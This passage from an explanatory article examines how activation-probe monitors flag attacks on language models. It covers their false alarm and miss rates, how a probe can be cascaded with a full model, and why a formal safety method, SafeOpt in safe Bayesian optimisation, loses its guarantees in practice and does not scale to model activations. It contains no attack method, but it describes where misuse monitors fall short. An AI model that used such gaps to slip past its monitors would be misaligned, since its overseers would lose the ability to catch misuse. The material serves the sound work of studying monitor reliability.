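Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Their chosen probe falsely flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of the probe's alarms would be correct. That is roughly seven times the share in the first example, but still far too low to justify blocking every flagged user.

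A second check can make flagging more accurate. Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain to a full language model, and the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone. If two checks each catch 95% of unsafe inputs with 5% false alarms, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree raises the share of alarms that are correct from 0.2% to 3.5%. Two distance scores computed from the same features would gain much less, because they would tend to flag the same harmless inputs.

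### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Posterior variance does support a formal safety guarantee in one field, safe Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best settings of a machine or medical treatment while avoiding harmful ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, which dates from 2015. An unknown function f measures how well each setting works, and a setting is safe if f is at least some threshold h. SafeOpt starts from a few settings known to be safe.

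After each measurement, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process and computes a lower bound on f at every setting, equal to the posterior mean minus β times the posterior standard deviation. It treats a new setting as safe only if this bound, together with a limit on how fast f can change, guarantees that f is at least h there. Among the safe settings that might be best or might reveal more safe ones, it next tries the one whose value is most uncertain.

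The guarantee depends on β. Without noise, the link between variance and worst-case error means that if f has a norm of at most B, the prediction is wrong by at most B posterior standard deviations, so β = B is enough. With noise, a valid choice is

β = B + (R/s) √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

where R limits the size of the noise, s² is the noise variance used in the Gaussian process, and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail anywhere. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies the method to robots, notes that the underlying bound makes no assumption about how f arises. An adversary could choose f, as long as its norm stayed within the limit.

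This method does not need unsafe settings to be unfamiliar, because the Gaussian process models the safety measure itself. A familiar but unsafe setting fails the test because its posterior mean is low. High variance weakens the evidence that a setting is safe without counting as evidence of danger, so unfamiliar but harmless settings also fail at first. This only slows the search, whereas a chatbot that refused every unfamiliar request until it had evidence of safety would be of little use to many people.

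The weak point is the limit B on the norm. Consider a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, a prior variance of 1, a safety threshold of 0 and one noise-free measurement of 2. The Gaussian process's lower bound alone certifies settings as safe up to 0.42 length scales from the measurement when B = 3, but only up to 0.12 when B = 10. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that setting B too high makes the search overly cautious, while setting it too low may allow unsafe trials.

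Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of avoided the problem by fixing β at a convenient value such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2 on a randomly generated function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. In a separate test with 100 functions of norm 10, the true function left the supposed confidence band at one or more points in an average of 27% of datasets, and this rate varied widely between functions.

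Using the correct formula removes this error but still requires a value for B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently cannot derive B from what they usually know about a machine, so they cannot ensure safety in practice. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) concludes that the algorithm has no formal guarantee when B is fixed arbitrarily.

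One response is to estimate the norm from the data, as *PACSBO* does. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. But such estimates need further assumptions, because a narrow bump between the measured settings can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing any measurement.

Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety only on a known limit on how fast f can change, which engineers can interpret more easily. The guarantee then no longer depends on the posterior variance. Their algorithm performed better than SafeOpt on several classes of function.

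SafeOpt also works only in a few dimensions, because it checks every combination of settings on a grid. With ten values per setting, a machine with three settings has 1,000 combinations and one with ten settings has 10 billion. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and the operator would also need to measure harm and set a bound on how sharply it can change. Changing one word can make a harmless request harmful. If the features reflect that difference only slightly, any valid bound on the norm would be very large, and SafeOpt could certify almost nothing around each known safe request.
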